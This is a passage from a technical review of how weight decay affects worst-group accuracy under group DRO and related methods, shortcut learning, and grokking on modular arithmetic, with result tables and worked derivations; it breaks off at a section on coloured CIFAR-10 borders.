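| group DRO or equal draws, little or no regularization | 100.0 / 41.1 | 100 / 38 |
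| ordinary objective, regularized | 40.4 / 37.8 | 41 / 29 |
| group DRO or equal draws, regularized | 93.4 / 86.7 | 96 / 85 |

Like strong L2 regularization, training with clipped and noisy gradients helps under a group-aware objective but fails under the ordinary one, even without an increase in the L2 penalty. When the gap between training and test accuracy is small, the rare group's test accuracy follows its training accuracy, which depends on the objective.

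Kulynych and colleagues also found that the gap on CelebA narrowed as they strengthened the penalty, shortened training or made training more private. They infer that strong regularization helps because it enforces distributional generalization. Their theorem covers only stable methods such as private training, so the evidence for L2 and early stopping is empirical. Even for private training, the theorem's bound is loose at practical settings. At ε = 2, the bound on the gap is 76 percentage points, while the measured gap for blond men in the table is 11.

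They compared gradient noise with L2 on five datasets, using early stopping throughout, and neither was better on all five. With group DRO on MultiNLI, noise reached 78.0% and L2 75.9%. On a set of nature photographs grouped by type of organism, noise reached 56.4% and L2 67.3%. They warn against reading much into the ranking of methods, because the CelebA validation set has only 182 blond men and validation accuracy differed from test accuracy by up to 5 points.

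The norm still matters under the explanation based on gaps. The 2020 logistic regression experiments fixed the features and varied the penalty, so limiting the norm was enough to produce the improvement. The penalty did this by discouraging the model from memorising individual examples. In the deep networks, the successful methods all limit memorisation, and keeping the weight norm small is one of several ways to do so.

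### How strong the penalty has to be

*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) proves that a penalty too weak to affect the fit to the training data can't make much difference. The theory covers every method that weights the losses of training examples, including methods such as group DRO whose weights change during training. It applies to linear models and to very wide networks, which train almost like linear models.

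With squared loss, if a penalised and reweighted network ends with a training loss below ε, its output on any new example differs from that of an unpenalised ERM network by at most a constant times √ε, plus an error that vanishes as the network gets wider. With logistic loss, the network predicts the same class as the max-margin classifier except where that classifier's output is close to zero. The width of this region is proportional to 1/√(−ln 2ε), which shrinks very slowly as ε falls. Reducing the training loss from 0.01 to 0.000001 narrows the region by less than half, so the logistic result allows the weighting a larger effect than the squared-loss result does.

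A linear model trained on six handwritten digits, five zeros and a one, illustrates the result. At a penalty of 0.1, ERM, reweighting and group DRO all fitted the digits perfectly and arrived at the same weights. At a penalty of 10, none fitted the digits perfectly, and the three sets of weights differed.

These theorems show that a strong penalty is necessary, not that it is sufficient. They also assume that the penalty is on the distance from the starting weights instead of the norm of the weights, and that training continues for a very long time. A 300-pass run from pretrained weights may stop well before that point, which could be why group DRO was already ahead of ERM on Waterbirds at the default penalty.

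### Later pretrained models

Experiments from 2026 give no single answer to whether group DRO still needs strong decay. The most direct test is by Feng, Liao and Lin (2026), in *Rank2Replace*, who trained small networks on features from a frozen, pretrained image encoder. They averaged worst-group accuracy over four datasets, including Waterbirds and CelebA, and let a vision-language model assign the groups. The effect of raising weight decay from 0 to 0.1 under group DRO depended on the learning rate:

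| Learning rate | No decay | Decay of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 53.4 | 58.2 |
| 0.001 | 58.3 | 49.3 |

The best result with strong decay is thus no better than the best result without it. Decay and learning rate acted together here, as they probably did in 2019. The pattern was different for invariant risk minimization, a method that looks for features with the same relation to the label in every environment. At the higher learning rate, the same decay raised its worst-group accuracy from 51.1% to 60.5%.

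Stronger decay did help in a language model. In *STaR-DRO*, Fodeh, Puthiaraju and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama models to label messages between patients and clinicians, using a variant of group DRO that only ever increases the weight of hard groups. In a 3-billion-parameter model, a decay of 0.1 gave a lower validation loss than 0.01 in all nine groups. Losses ranged from about 0.22 to 0.34 with the weaker decay and from 0.21 to 0.29 with the stronger. They describe this as a roughly twofold reduction in spread, but the figures imply a reduction of a third. Because the groups are kinds of message, such as shared decision-making, rather than combinations of a label and a shortcut, the result is more about uneven difficulty than spurious cues.

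Group DRO can also improve results when weight decay is very small. In *Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification via KL-Regularised Group Distributionally Robust* (2026), a small pretrained network classified CT scans with a decay of 0.0001, and plain group DRO did better than a weighted version of the ordinary loss. The comparison used an F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, rather than worst-group accuracy.

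Group DRO is less promising when applied after ordinary training has finished. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) tested this, tuning only weight decay. Group DRO improved average group accuracy on most datasets, but the training losses were often so low at the start that the weights hardly changed. On one artificial dataset of squares, where the original classifier misclassified nearly all the minority examples, group DRO corrected about half of them and lost some accuracy on the majority.

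## Training without group labels

Group DRO and reweighting need the group of every training example, which can be expensive to collect. For example, grouping online comments by the people they mention requires someone to mark every demographic identity in every comment. Without such labels, some researchers use strong weight decay to make a network rely more on its shortcut, so that they can identify minority examples from its mistakes, while others have found that strong weight decay can make a network rely on the shortcut less.

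### Strengthening the shortcut to find the minority

*Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) trains two models in sequence. The first is trained with ERM, and the training examples it misclassifies form the *error set*. The second is trained on each example in the error set many times per pass (100 times on Waterbirds, 50 on CelebA) and on every other example once.

This requires a first model that relies on the shortcut and also fails to memorise the exceptions. In the bird example, with its 50 exceptions in 1,000 photographs, these two conditions hold over different ranges of λ. Let m₁ be the margin on a majority photograph, m₂ the margin on a training exception, and q = 1/(1 + e^m) the size of the logistic loss's slope at margin m. Setting the slope of the penalised loss to zero gives

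λm₁ = 9.6q₁ − 0.4q₂

λm₂ = 0.6q₂ − 7.6q₁

A new exception gets a margin of (0.5q₂ − 7.6q₁)/λ. The missing 0.1q₂ is what the model gained by memorising the training exception's own noise. Solving these equations gives three ranges:

| λ | The 50 training exceptions | New exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| above 0.056 | wrong | wrong |
| 0.005 to 0.056 | correct | wrong |
| below 0.005 | correct | correct |

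In the middle range, the model still relies on the background but makes no training errors. The training errors match the minority only under the strong penalty.

On real data, the error sets contained most of the worst group, the group where ERM had its lowest accuracy. CivilComments, the fourth dataset here, contains toxic and non-toxic online comments, and the shortcut is mentions of demographic groups.

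| Dataset | Worst group's share of training data | Its share of the error set | Part of the worst group in the error set | Worst-group accuracy: ERM / Just Train Twice / group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.2% | 19.1% | 87.5% | 72.6 / 86.7 / 91.4 |
| CelebA | 0.9% | 9.4% | 94.7% | 47.2 / 81.1 / 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 1.0% | 2.2% | 67.1% | 67.9 / 72.6 / 77.7 |
| CivilComments | 0.9% | 7.8% | 96.9% | 57.4 / 69.3 / 69.9 |

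Rare labels are also overrepresented among the errors. More than half of the Waterbirds error set is waterbirds on water, a majority group with the rarer label, and removing them lowered worst-group accuracy by 6 points. On CivilComments, toxic comments were about 8.5 times as common in the error set as in the training data, whichever identity they mentioned.

Liu and colleagues used the same L2 strength for both models, 1 on Waterbirds and 0.1 on CelebA. The repeated examples make up much more of the second model's loss, so a strong penalty can limit memorisation without sacrificing accuracy on the minority groups, as it did under group DRO. The same λ can therefore favour the shortcut in the first stage and the core feature in the second.

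### How strong is a decay of 1?

Zhang, Sohoni and colleagues (2022), in *Correct-N-Contrast*, chose the same strengths for their first models, explicitly to stop them from memorising the labels. Their second model learns to make its internal representations more similar for two examples with the same label but different predictions from the first model, and less similar for two with different labels but the same prediction. Worst-group accuracy reached 88.5% on Waterbirds and 88.8% on CelebA.

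The same λ produced different amounts of decay because the learning rates and training times differed. The last column below gives the total shrinkage of a weight that doesn't affect the loss, including the tenfold effect of momentum.

| First model | λ | Learning rate | Passes | Shrinkage of an unused weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just Train Twice, Waterbirds | 1 | 0.00001 | 60 | 36% |
| Just Train Twice, CelebA | 0.1 | 0.00001 | 1 | 1% |
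| Correct-N-Contrast, Waterbirds | 1 | 0.001 | 300 | over 99.9% |
| Correct-N-Contrast, CelebA | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 50 | 99.8% |

In Just Train Twice on CelebA, weight decay hardly acts before the first stage ends, so the short training must be what prevents memorisation. Training time also mattered on Waterbirds, where the final accuracy was high if the first model trained for 40 to 60 passes over the data and lower with much less or much more training. Weight decay acts faster in Correct-N-Contrast on Waterbirds, where it halves an unused weight every 69 steps, or in less than two passes.

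Zhang and colleagues report that their first models predicted the background with 94.7% accuracy and gender with 84.0%. If they measured this on the training data, the background figure is weak evidence that the model relied on the background, because a model that labeled every bird correctly would match the background 95% of the time. The gender figure is more informative, because the hair labels match gender on only about 55% of the CelebA training photographs.

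Puli and colleagues later ran Correct-N-Contrast and Just Train Twice with Adam and a weight decay of at most 0.1, using the same decay and learning rate for both stages of Correct-N-Contrast. On Waterbirds, Correct-N-Contrast reached a worst-group accuracy of only 68.0%, and Just Train Twice reached 71.7%. They attribute the Correct-N-Contrast result to the lack of a large decay in the first stage, although the change of optimiser may also have contributed.

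### Weakening the shortcut by tuning ERM

The same study found that larger weight decay can coincide with less reliance on the shortcut, even under ERM. Puli and colleagues trained a ResNet50 on CelebA with two learning rates, 0.0001 and 0.00001, and four decay strengths from 0.0001 to 0.1. Worst-group accuracy varied by more than 20 points across the eight combinations. Only two exceeded 60%. The best reached 72.8%, close to the 75.2% that Just Train Twice reached in the same experiments. They report that Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, had also found that tuning learning rate and weight decay brings ERM close to the two-stage methods.

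Their explanation is that a large learning rate and weight decay make training unstable, which stops the margins from growing. A model that relies on the shortcut tends to have larger margins on the majority than on the minority, so limiting all margins also limits that difference.

The evidence comes from the loss curves of two runs. In the run with the larger settings, the best model had a logistic loss of about 0.4 on both the majority and the minority, in training and in testing, which corresponds to a margin of only about 0.7. In the other run, which was 20 points worse, the loss was higher on the minority than on the majority.

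The ResNet50's normalisation layers could explain why the two settings work together. When decay shrinks the weights before such a layer, the next gradient step becomes larger relative to those weights. Strong decay can therefore keep training noisy, especially at a high learning rate.

The two runs don't separate the effects of weight decay and learning rate, because both settings changed at once. Relying less on gender could also have made the losses equal, rather than the other way around. Chance also had a large effect. The 72.8% is an average over two random seeds with a standard deviation of 9.4, so the results from those two seeds were at least 13 points apart.

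In the 2019 experiments on CelebA, by contrast, a strong penalty did not help ERM. That run used gradient descent with momentum and a tenfold lower learning rate, whereas the best run here used Adam at the higher of its two rates. The dataset may matter too, because gender helps a network with small weights less in CelebA than the backgrounds do in Waterbirds. On Waterbirds, tuned ERM reached only 70.8%, below the 72.6% that Liu and colleagues had obtained.

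### Controlling the margins directly

If limited margins are what helps, a loss function can limit them without relying on unstable training. Puli and colleagues tested four such losses, which they call *margin control*. One of them, *σ-damp*, replaces the margin m in the logistic loss with

m(1 − σ(m/T))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) and T is a constant. This expression rises with m, peaks at m = 1.278T and then falls, so the loss is lowest at that margin and increases again beyond it. (They give the best margin as 0.278T, which is actually the value of the damped expression at the peak.)

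Another, *spectral decoupling*, comes from earlier work by Pezeshki and colleagues. It adds a penalty on the square of the model's output:

log(1 + e^(−m)) + λf(x)²

This penalty resembles an L2 penalty but acts on outputs instead of weights. At λ = 0.1, the loss on each example is lowest at a margin of about 1.18. In the four-point problem, a core weight of 1.18 and a shortcut weight of zero give every example this margin, whatever the majority's share. An L2 penalty on the weights leaves some weight on the shortcut unless the groups are equal in size.

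The table gives worst-group accuracy for settings tuned with and without group labels in the validation set. For the real datasets, the margin-control losses had different settings for each class because the classes differ in size.

| Method | CelebA: with / without | Waterbirds: with / without | CivilComments: with / without |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 72.8 / 57.5 | 70.8 / 69.1 | 60.1 / 60.7 |
| Just Train Twice | 75.2 / 53.3 | 71.7 / 71.7 | 69.9 / 53.4 |
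| Correct-N-Contrast | 81.1 / 67.8 | 68.0 / 60.0 | 68.8 / 61.4 |
| σ-damp | 79.4 / 70.8 | 78.6 / 74.8 | 69.6 / 65.6 |
| Spectral decoupling | 81.4 / 70.3 | 80.5 / 78.7 | 69.9 / 67.8 |

Margin control was also less sensitive to learning rate and weight decay, which strongly affected ERM. On CelebA, all four losses exceeded 70% at all eight combinations of the two.

But equal margins don't guarantee that a large network ignores the shortcut. The proof by Puli and colleagues covers only models with fewer inputs than training examples, and they note that larger models have many equal-margin solutions. In the bird example, a model that uses the background and memorises the exceptions can give every photograph a margin of 1, as can a model that uses the bird. When there are few exceptions, the background solution has the smaller norm. Weight decay therefore still affects which solution the model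 learns.

### Shortcuts that survive margin control

In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) argue that large margins are not the only major cause of shortcut learning. They study linear networks using the *neural tangent kernel*, which measures how much a gradient step on one example changes the output on another. Its *eigenfunctions* are patterns in the output that the network learns at separate speeds, faster for larger eigenvalues.

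Their data form clusters, and the shortcut corresponds to the clusters with the most examples. These clusters produce the eigenfunctions with the largest eigenvalues, so the network learns the shortcut first. It also keeps relying on it. If the cluster centres are at right angles to each other, the best fit under squared loss gives the direction of a cluster a weight of size

πr/(v + πr²)

where π is the cluster's share of the data, r is the distance of its centre from zero, and v is the average variance within clusters. Take r = 1, a majority cluster with 47.5% of the data and a minority cluster with 2.5%. With v = 0.1, the weights are 0.83 and 0.20. With v = 0.001, they are nearly equal, at 0.998 and 0.96.

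Adding an L2 penalty of strength λ to the squared loss replaces the variance v in this formula with v + λ, so weight decay makes the imbalance worse.

Squared loss already controls margins by penalising those above 1. Spectral decoupling behaves similarly when margins are small, and at λ = 0.1 it is close to a squared loss with a target margin of 1.11. This fits the claim by Lim and colleagues that shortcut features can still dominate a linear network's decision boundary under spectral decoupling.

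Their result is compatible with the theorem on equal margins, where the core feature has the same strength in every example and a linear model can therefore give all of them the same margin. When examples scatter around the centre of their cluster, a linear model can't do this, and the larger clusters have more influence on the boundary. Lim and colleagues saw the same effect in a small nonlinear network trained on four clusters, where the boundary favoured the larger clusters when the clusters were wide but depended only on their positions when they were very narrow.

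### Weight decay behind explanation-guided training

Instead of group labels, some methods use *masks* that mark the irrelevant parts of each training image. "Right for the right reasons", a method from 2017, minimises

ordinary loss + λ‖mask × input gradient‖² + β‖w‖²

The input gradient measures how much the output changes with each pixel, so the middle term penalizes any response to irrelevant pixels. The last term is ordinary weight decay.

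*Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* compares this method with several successors on DecoyMNIST, a set of handwritten digits with a grey patch in one corner. The patch's shade matches the digit exactly in training but is unrelated to it in testing. Worst-group accuracy was 22.4% for ERM, 85.4% for "right for the right reasons" and 94.7% for Cert-R4, a new method that limits how much the input gradient can change when the masked pixels change.

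An appendix reports experiments that vary both the share of training images with masks and the strength of weight decay. The four methods whose accuracy didn't depend on the share of images with masks became much less accurate as the decay moved away from its tuned value. Decay strength made little difference to Cert-R4, which needed no weight decay, and its accuracy collapsed only when there were no masks. On DecoyDERM, a similar dataset of skin images, having fewer masks slightly reduced accuracy for most methods, and weight decay remained important.

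These results make it hard to credit the masks for the gain from 22.4% to 85.4%, because the ERM baseline had no weight decay. A fair test would compare the mask-based methods with ERM at the same tuned decay. The study's main comparison of different mask shares also lowered weight decay in proportion as the number of masks fell. The older methods lost accuracy rapidly as masks became scarcer, but the weaker decay could have caused much of that loss.

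Weight decay may help on DecoyMNIST because classifying digits by shade requires larger weights than classifying them by shape. To separate ten evenly spaced shades between 0 and 1 with a margin of 1, a linear classifier needs slopes that differ by 18 between neighbouring digits, and so by 162 between the first and the last. A digit's shape involves many pixels, each of which can have a small weight. The study doesn't measure these weight norms.

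### Choosing the strength without group labels

Methods that train without group labels usually still need them to choose the decay strength. When Liu and colleagues tuned Just Train Twice for average validation accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy, its worst-group test accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA. Across the methods they tested, tuning for the average typically selected a weaker L2 penalty and longer training. Zhang and colleagues also used group labels to select their first model, choosing the one with the largest gap between average and worst-group validation accuracy. Idrissi and colleagues conclude that group labels matter more for selecting a model than for training it.

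In Puli and colleagues' experiments, ERM scored 15 points lower on CelebA when tuned without group labels, but less than 2 points lower on Waterbirds. The loss on Waterbirds is small partly because half of each kind of bird in its validation set appears on each background. They tuned for accuracy averaged over the two labels, and on such a set this average falls when a model relies on the background. A validation set with the same correlation as the training data would have shown that reliance less clearly.

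A small labelled set can be enough for tuning. Just Train Twice still reached 86.9% on Waterbirds when Liu and colleagues tuned it on 119 validation photographs, but only 76.0% when they used half as many.

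## Modular arithmetic: from memorised answers to a general rule

In many of the image experiments, training ended before weight decay had much time to act. Researchers have trained networks on small arithmetic tasks for longer and with stronger decay, and these networks can switch from one solution to another while their training accuracy stays at 100%. The usual task is *modular addition*, in which the network receives two whole numbers a and b from 0 to 112 and must output the remainder when a + b is divided by 113. There are 12,769 such pairs. A network trained on a third of them soon answers every training question correctly but gets most of the others wrong. Thousands of steps later, its accuracy on the unseen pairs climbs to almost 100%, often abruptly. Power and colleagues discovered this delayed jump and named it *grokking*.

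The network's first solution here is memorisation, not a shortcut. No spurious feature goes with the answer, and a table of memorised answers is useless on new pairs, whereas a shortcut still works on new majority examples. The norms differ too. A memorising network has to store every training example, while a network with a shortcut has to store only the exceptions. So grokking can show that weight decay moves a network off a perfect fit, but not that it will do so when the first fit is a cheap shortcut. (Researchers have since extended the account to a real shortcut, coloured borders on CIFAR-10 images.)

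### Logits per unit of weight norm

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, explain the jump by comparing the norms of the two solutions. A network gives each possible answer a score, its *logit*, and the answer with the highest logit wins. A *circuit* is an internal mechanism that computes logits, and its *efficiency* is how large the logits are for a given weight norm. On their account, grokking happens when three conditions hold:

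- A memorising circuit and a generalising circuit can both fit the training data.
- The generalising circuit is more efficient.
- The network learns the generalising circuit more slowly.

The cross-entropy loss, the many-class version of the logistic loss, keeps falling as the logits for the correct answers grow, while weight decay penalises the weights that produce those logits. Once the generalising circuit starts to form, shifting weight norm from the memorising circuit to the generalising one gives the same logits with a smaller penalty.

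Varma and colleagues used a simulation with two fixed lookup tables, each multiplied by a learned weight, to check that these conditions are sufficient. When all three conditions held, test loss fell late. When they made the generalising table less efficient, test loss never fell, and when both tables were equally quick to learn, test loss fell without a delay.

Whether the memorising circuit disappears or only weakens depends on the network's depth. In a ReLU network with κ layers and no biases, multiplying all the weights by c multiplies the output by c^κ. If a circuit needs a norm of P to produce a logit of 1, it therefore needs w^(1/κ)·P to produce a logit of w. When the two circuits use separate weights, the total squared norm is

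w_gen^(2/κ)·P_gen² + w_mem^(2/κ)·P_mem²

and the training loss depends only on the sum w_gen + w_mem. With κ = 1, the cheapest split gives each circuit a logit in inverse proportion to its P², much as ridge regression divides weight between two features. With κ of 2 or more, the whole logit goes to the more efficient circuit.

In this model, λ changes the total logit but not the fraction each circuit contributes. In the bird example, a strong penalty favoured the background because it left the exceptions unfitted. Here both circuits fit every training example, so a stronger penalty can't change the balance in that way.

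### A critical dataset size

The generalising circuit already gives the right answer for any new training pair, so its norm need not grow with the dataset, whereas the memorising circuit has to store each new pair. The bird example works the same way if the background is left out. Memorising one photograph to a margin of 1 adds 0.01 to the squared norm, so memorising n photographs adds n/100. The core feature adds 1 at any n, so the two are equal at 100 photographs, and memorising adds less only below that number. Varma and colleagues call the size at which the two circuits are equally efficient the *critical dataset size*.

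To measure the efficiency of memorisation and generalisation separately, they trained one-layer transformers with AdamW. For memorisation, they used random labels, which have no general rule to learn. For generalisation, they used large datasets and kept only networks in which more than 95% of the logits' norm came from the known trigonometric solution, which treats the numbers as angles. The parameter norm needed to produce a given logit rose with dataset size for memorisation but stayed flat for the general rule. Efficiency also varied a lot between random seeds, and the most efficient memorising networks were more efficient than some generalising ones, so the critical dataset size differs between runs.

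The theory predicted that shrinking the dataset should reverse grokking. Varma and colleagues trained networks on all the pairs until they generalised perfectly, then continued training on a subset. Below a certain subset size, test accuracy dropped sharply to nearly zero, an effect they call *ungrokking*. The accuracy curves for different strengths of weight decay almost coincided, as the theory predicts if only the relative norms matter. They found the same pattern on other algorithmic tasks.

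Ungrokking is stronger evidence than grokking, because a late rise in test accuracy could mean only that the rule takes a long time to learn. These networks had already learned the rule, and further training replaced it with memorisation even though the rule still fitted every remaining training example.

Close to the critical size, the theory predicted that either one circuit would dominate or both would contribute to the logits and test accuracy would settle at a middling level, an outcome called *semi-grokking*. In 200 runs on between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs, at least six clearly showed semi-grokking by the end of training, including one that settled at 83% test accuracy. Many others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of passes before generalising fully. This evidence is weaker, because the theory allowed either outcome and few runs ended in the mixed state.

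### A fast fit and a slow drift

Krogh and Hertz had shown that in linear models, weight decay moves the weights through a set of solutions that all fit the training data perfectly. *Omnigrok* (2022), by Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, proposed informally that grokking is the same process in a neural network. Training first reaches a solution that has a large norm and generalises poorly, and weight decay then slowly reduces the norm to a range where the network generalises. By starting from unusually large weights, they also produced grokking on images and sentiment analysis.

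Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, prove that the two phases exist for a broad class of losses. They study gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps:

dw/dt = −∇F(w) − λw

where F is the training loss. As λ approaches zero, the path splits into two parts.

1. Over any fixed length of time, the weights follow the path they would take without decay, towards a set M of points where the gradient of F is zero. In an overparameterised network, these are typically perfect fits.
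2. At times of order 1/λ, the weights drift along M. The pull of weight decay is −λw. Any part of it that points out of M meets a restoring gradient from the loss, so only the part along M moves the weights, and the norm falls.

A model with two weights, u and v, and output uv illustrates both parts. Let the loss be (uv − 1)²/2, so that M is the curve uv = 1, and suppose the fast phase ends at u = 4 and v = 0.25, where the squared norm is 16.1. During the drift, u² − v² shrinks in proportion to e^(−2λt). The squared norm falls to 2.9 by t = 1/λ and approaches 2, its minimum on M, as u and v approach 1.

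The output stays at 1 throughout this drift, so the large fall in norm does not change the model's predictions. The theorem concerns only optimisation, and as Boursier and colleagues stress, it does not imply that test loss improves. The effect on test loss depends on which functions the low-norm points of M compute.

The theorem requires F to be smooth, which excludes ReLU networks. M must also be a smooth surface of local minima, with the loss curving upwards at some minimum rate in every direction off the surface. Finally, the weights must stay bounded when training without decay. This rules out cross-entropy loss on data the network can separate, where the weights grow without limit, so the theorem does not cover Varma and colleagues' experiments.

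The limit points satisfy only the first-order conditions for a minimum of the norm on M, so they may not have the smallest norm overall. The norm can have several local minima on a curved M, and if the drift settles at a strict local minimum, training with a small enough λ stays near it.

In one of Boursier and colleagues' experiments, the drift does lead to a general rule. They trained a product of two matrices to reproduce half the entries of a 20 × 20 matrix with only three independent rows (rank 3). With λ = 0.001, the training loss was close to zero by about t = 1, but the rank of the reconstruction was too high. All but three of its singular values (the strengths of its independent components) then decayed, and by t = 10,000 the reconstruction matched the true matrix, including the hidden entries. Weight decay helps here because penalising the squared entries of the two factors acts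 like an L1 penalty on the singular values of their product.

### How much decay, and for how long

With a learning rate of η, a time of 1/λ is 1/(ηλ) steps. Grokking experiments often use AdamW with λ = 1 and η = 0.001, which halves an unused weight every 693 steps.

In *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on addition modulo 23 at 7,560 combinations of learning rate (η) and weight decay (λ). Among the runs that generalised, the step at which test accuracy began to rise was proportional to 1/(ηλ). If ηλ was too small, the network was still memorising after 24,000 steps. If λ was too large, the network could not learn the rule, or could not even fit the training data.

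Their explanation gives decay a different role from lowering the norm. With squared loss, decay prevents the network from fitting its targets exactly. In the simplest case, the fraction of a target pattern left unfitted is

κλ/(Λ + κλ)

where κ is the number of layers, as before, Λ measures how easily the network's current features can produce that pattern, and λ is suitably scaled. The general rule depends on patterns that the early features produce poorly, so these keep the largest errors, and the errors continue to drive learning after training accuracy reaches 100%. The 1/(ηλ) timing can't confirm this account on its own, though. Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, derives the same scaling, with a factor for momentum, for linear models whose features never change.

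Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, add a factor for the distance the norm has to fall. Their delay is of the order of

(1/ηλ)·ln(‖w_mem‖²/‖w_gen‖²)

where the two norms are those at memorisation and after generalisation. In their experiments the squared norms differed by a factor of 7.5 to 28.5, which gives roughly 2,000 to 3,400 steps at ηλ = 0.001. They restrict the law to a middle range of λ. Below that range the network effectively stays at memorisation, and above it training can't reach the general rule. The formula puts the delay at λ = 0.01 at a hundred times that at λ = 1, so a network that seems stuck under weak decay may only need longer training.

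*Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (Kataria, 2026) tested 384 configurations of two-hidden-layer networks trained with AdamW and found a weaker dependence on λ. The time to generalise scaled as λ^(−0.64) and roughly as the inverse square of the fraction of pairs used for training. Kataria conjectures that memorisation is stable when λ is below about 1. But only 59 of the 356 completed runs failed to generalise, and even if all 59 had a λ below 1, most of the completed runs in that range generalised.

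### Generalising while the norm rises

In *When Data Falls Short*, Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025) report networks that generalise without weight decay while their weight norm keeps increasing. They conclude that grokking requires neither weight decay nor a falling norm, and present this as evidence against the circuit efficiency explanation.

However, each of their networks was a student trained to imitate the output probabilities of a teacher that had already grokked a related task. The teacher had learned addition modulo 113, and the student's task was addition modulo 107. The outputs of a teacher that uses the general rule contain information about that rule, so the training labels alone don't determine whether the student memorises or generalises. When Singh and colleagues trained networks on 30% of the pairs without a teacher, those with weight decay generalised, while those without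 it had not generalised after 15,000 iterations.

They also report that distillation works below the critical dataset size, which they put at about 25% of the pairs. This threshold probably differs from the one Varma and colleagues define. Without a teacher, networks trained on 20% of the pairs modulo 107 (about 2,290 examples) failed to generalise within 30,000 iterations. Varma and colleagues saw full generalisation modulo 113 with fewer examples, but some of their runs took millions of passes. The networks trained on 20% may therefore have failed because they learned slowly, not because memorisation had a lower norm.

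*Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) gives stronger evidence without a teacher, and traces many failures to rounding. After a network has memorised its training set, it can keep lowering the cross-entropy loss just by scaling up its logits. The loss adds up the exponentials of all the logits, and 32-bit arithmetic rounds the others away once the correct logit leads by about 17. The computed loss is then exactly zero, the gradient for the correct answer vanishes, and learning stops.

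Replacing the exponential in the softmax with *StableMax*, a function that grows only linearly for positive logits, let networks trained on 40% of the pairs modulo 113 generalise without weight decay. With the ordinary loss, the same networks stayed at chance. The weight norm rose substantially during the successful runs. In another experiment, removing the part of each gradient step that only scales up the logits eliminated most of the delay before generalisation.

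These results disprove the claim that the norm has to fall. They are weaker evidence against circuit efficiency, which concerns the norm needed for logits of a given size. The norm can rise while a network shifts to a more efficient solution, as in linear models trained without decay, whose weights grow while turning towards the max-margin classifier. The results would contradict the theory only if they showed that the general rule needs a larger norm than memorisation for logits of the same size. Varma and colleagues acknowledge that their explanation is incomplete because grokking can occur without decay, and they suggest that gradient descent itself has a similar bias.

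Weight decay may also matter after a network has generalised. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) reports that when networks were trained for very long periods, test accuracy could later collapse without decay but stayed near its peak with λ = 0.01.

### Holding the norm fixed

A falling norm could also result from generalisation, because a network that has found the rule can work with smaller weights. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) raises this possibility and argues that the size of each update relative to the weights matters more than the norm.

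Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, tested whether the weight norm causally affects when a network generalises. They let a network memorise addition modulo 59, then rescaled its weights after every step to hold the norm at a chosen value. Without rescaling, the network generalised when its norm had fallen to about 55. The table gives the median number of steps to generalise at four fixed norms.

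| Norm held at | Learning rate 0.001 | Learning rate 0.008 |
|---|---|---|
| 46.4 | 1,492 | 587 |
| 54.6 | 4,077 | 1,256 |
| 62.8 | 13,426 | 8,007 |
| 71.0 | 27,925 | 16,893 |

The network generalised at every norm, so it doesn't need to cross a threshold, which *Omnigrok* had suggested it must. But it took 19 times as long when the norm was about 50% larger. Smaller updates relative to the weights can't explain most of this slowdown. Raising the learning rate eightfold makes each relative update eight times larger but speeds up generalisation by a factor of only 1.7 to 3.2, and lowering the norm from 71.0 to 46.4 makes each relative update only about 1.5 times larger.

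The rescaling also cancels almost all of the decay, because AdamW shrinks all the weight matrices by the same factor and the rescaling restores them. A memorising network can therefore find the general rule without a falling norm or effective decay, as long as something else limits the norm. When the norm is fixed, a network can increase its logits only by using its weights more efficiently, which is what Varma and colleagues' theory requires.

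On these tasks, weight decay seems to speed up generalisation rather than be required for it, although a network trained with ordinary cross-entropy and limited precision may never generalise without it. The link between generalisation and the weight norm also depends on the architecture. In a transformer with layer normalisation, holding the norm of any one group of weights above its usual value delayed generalisation by at most a factor of about two.

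### When the general rule needs larger weights

Weight decay accelerates grokking only if the general rule has a smaller weight norm than memorisation. In *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, Gning and Dohmatob (2026) analyse a model in which it does not. One input, the core feature, equals the label times a small constant ε, and the other d inputs are noise. The model's output is uv times the core feature plus a weighted sum of the noise inputs, and it trains on n examples with squared loss.

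With n = 400, d = 360 and ε = 0.01, the noise weights alone can fit most of the training labels with a squared norm of about 9. Producing the whole output through the core feature requires uv = 100, and therefore a squared norm of at least 200. The noise weights adjust quickly and give high training accuracy. The core weights grow slowly because their gradient is proportional to ε, and test accuracy rises only after they have grown. Even without weight decay, this model groks, and its test accuracy eventually reaches 100%.

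Adding decay lengthens the delay. It also reduces the core feature's final share of the output from 1 to about 1 − λ/(ε(1 − d/n)), or 1 − 1,000λ with these numbers. The model needs a share of at least 0.83 to reach 95% test accuracy, so it can't reach that accuracy if λ is above about 0.00017. At λ = 0.001, the core feature's share falls to about zero, and the model keeps its fit to the noise.

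## Coloured borders on CIFAR-10

Truong and Truong argue that networks abandon shortcuts in the same way that a grokking network moves from memorised answers to a general rule. Their *norm-hierarchy transition* is the most direct statement of the idea that weight decay makes a network abandon a shortcut. In their main test, they add coloured borders to CIFAR-10 images, with a different colour for each of the ten classes. Each training image gets its class's colour with probability ρ and one of the other nine colours otherwise. The border colour is the shortcut, and the pictured object is the core feature. *Clean accuracy* is accuracy on test images without borders, where guessing scores 10%.

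### Norm ratio, delay and three regimes

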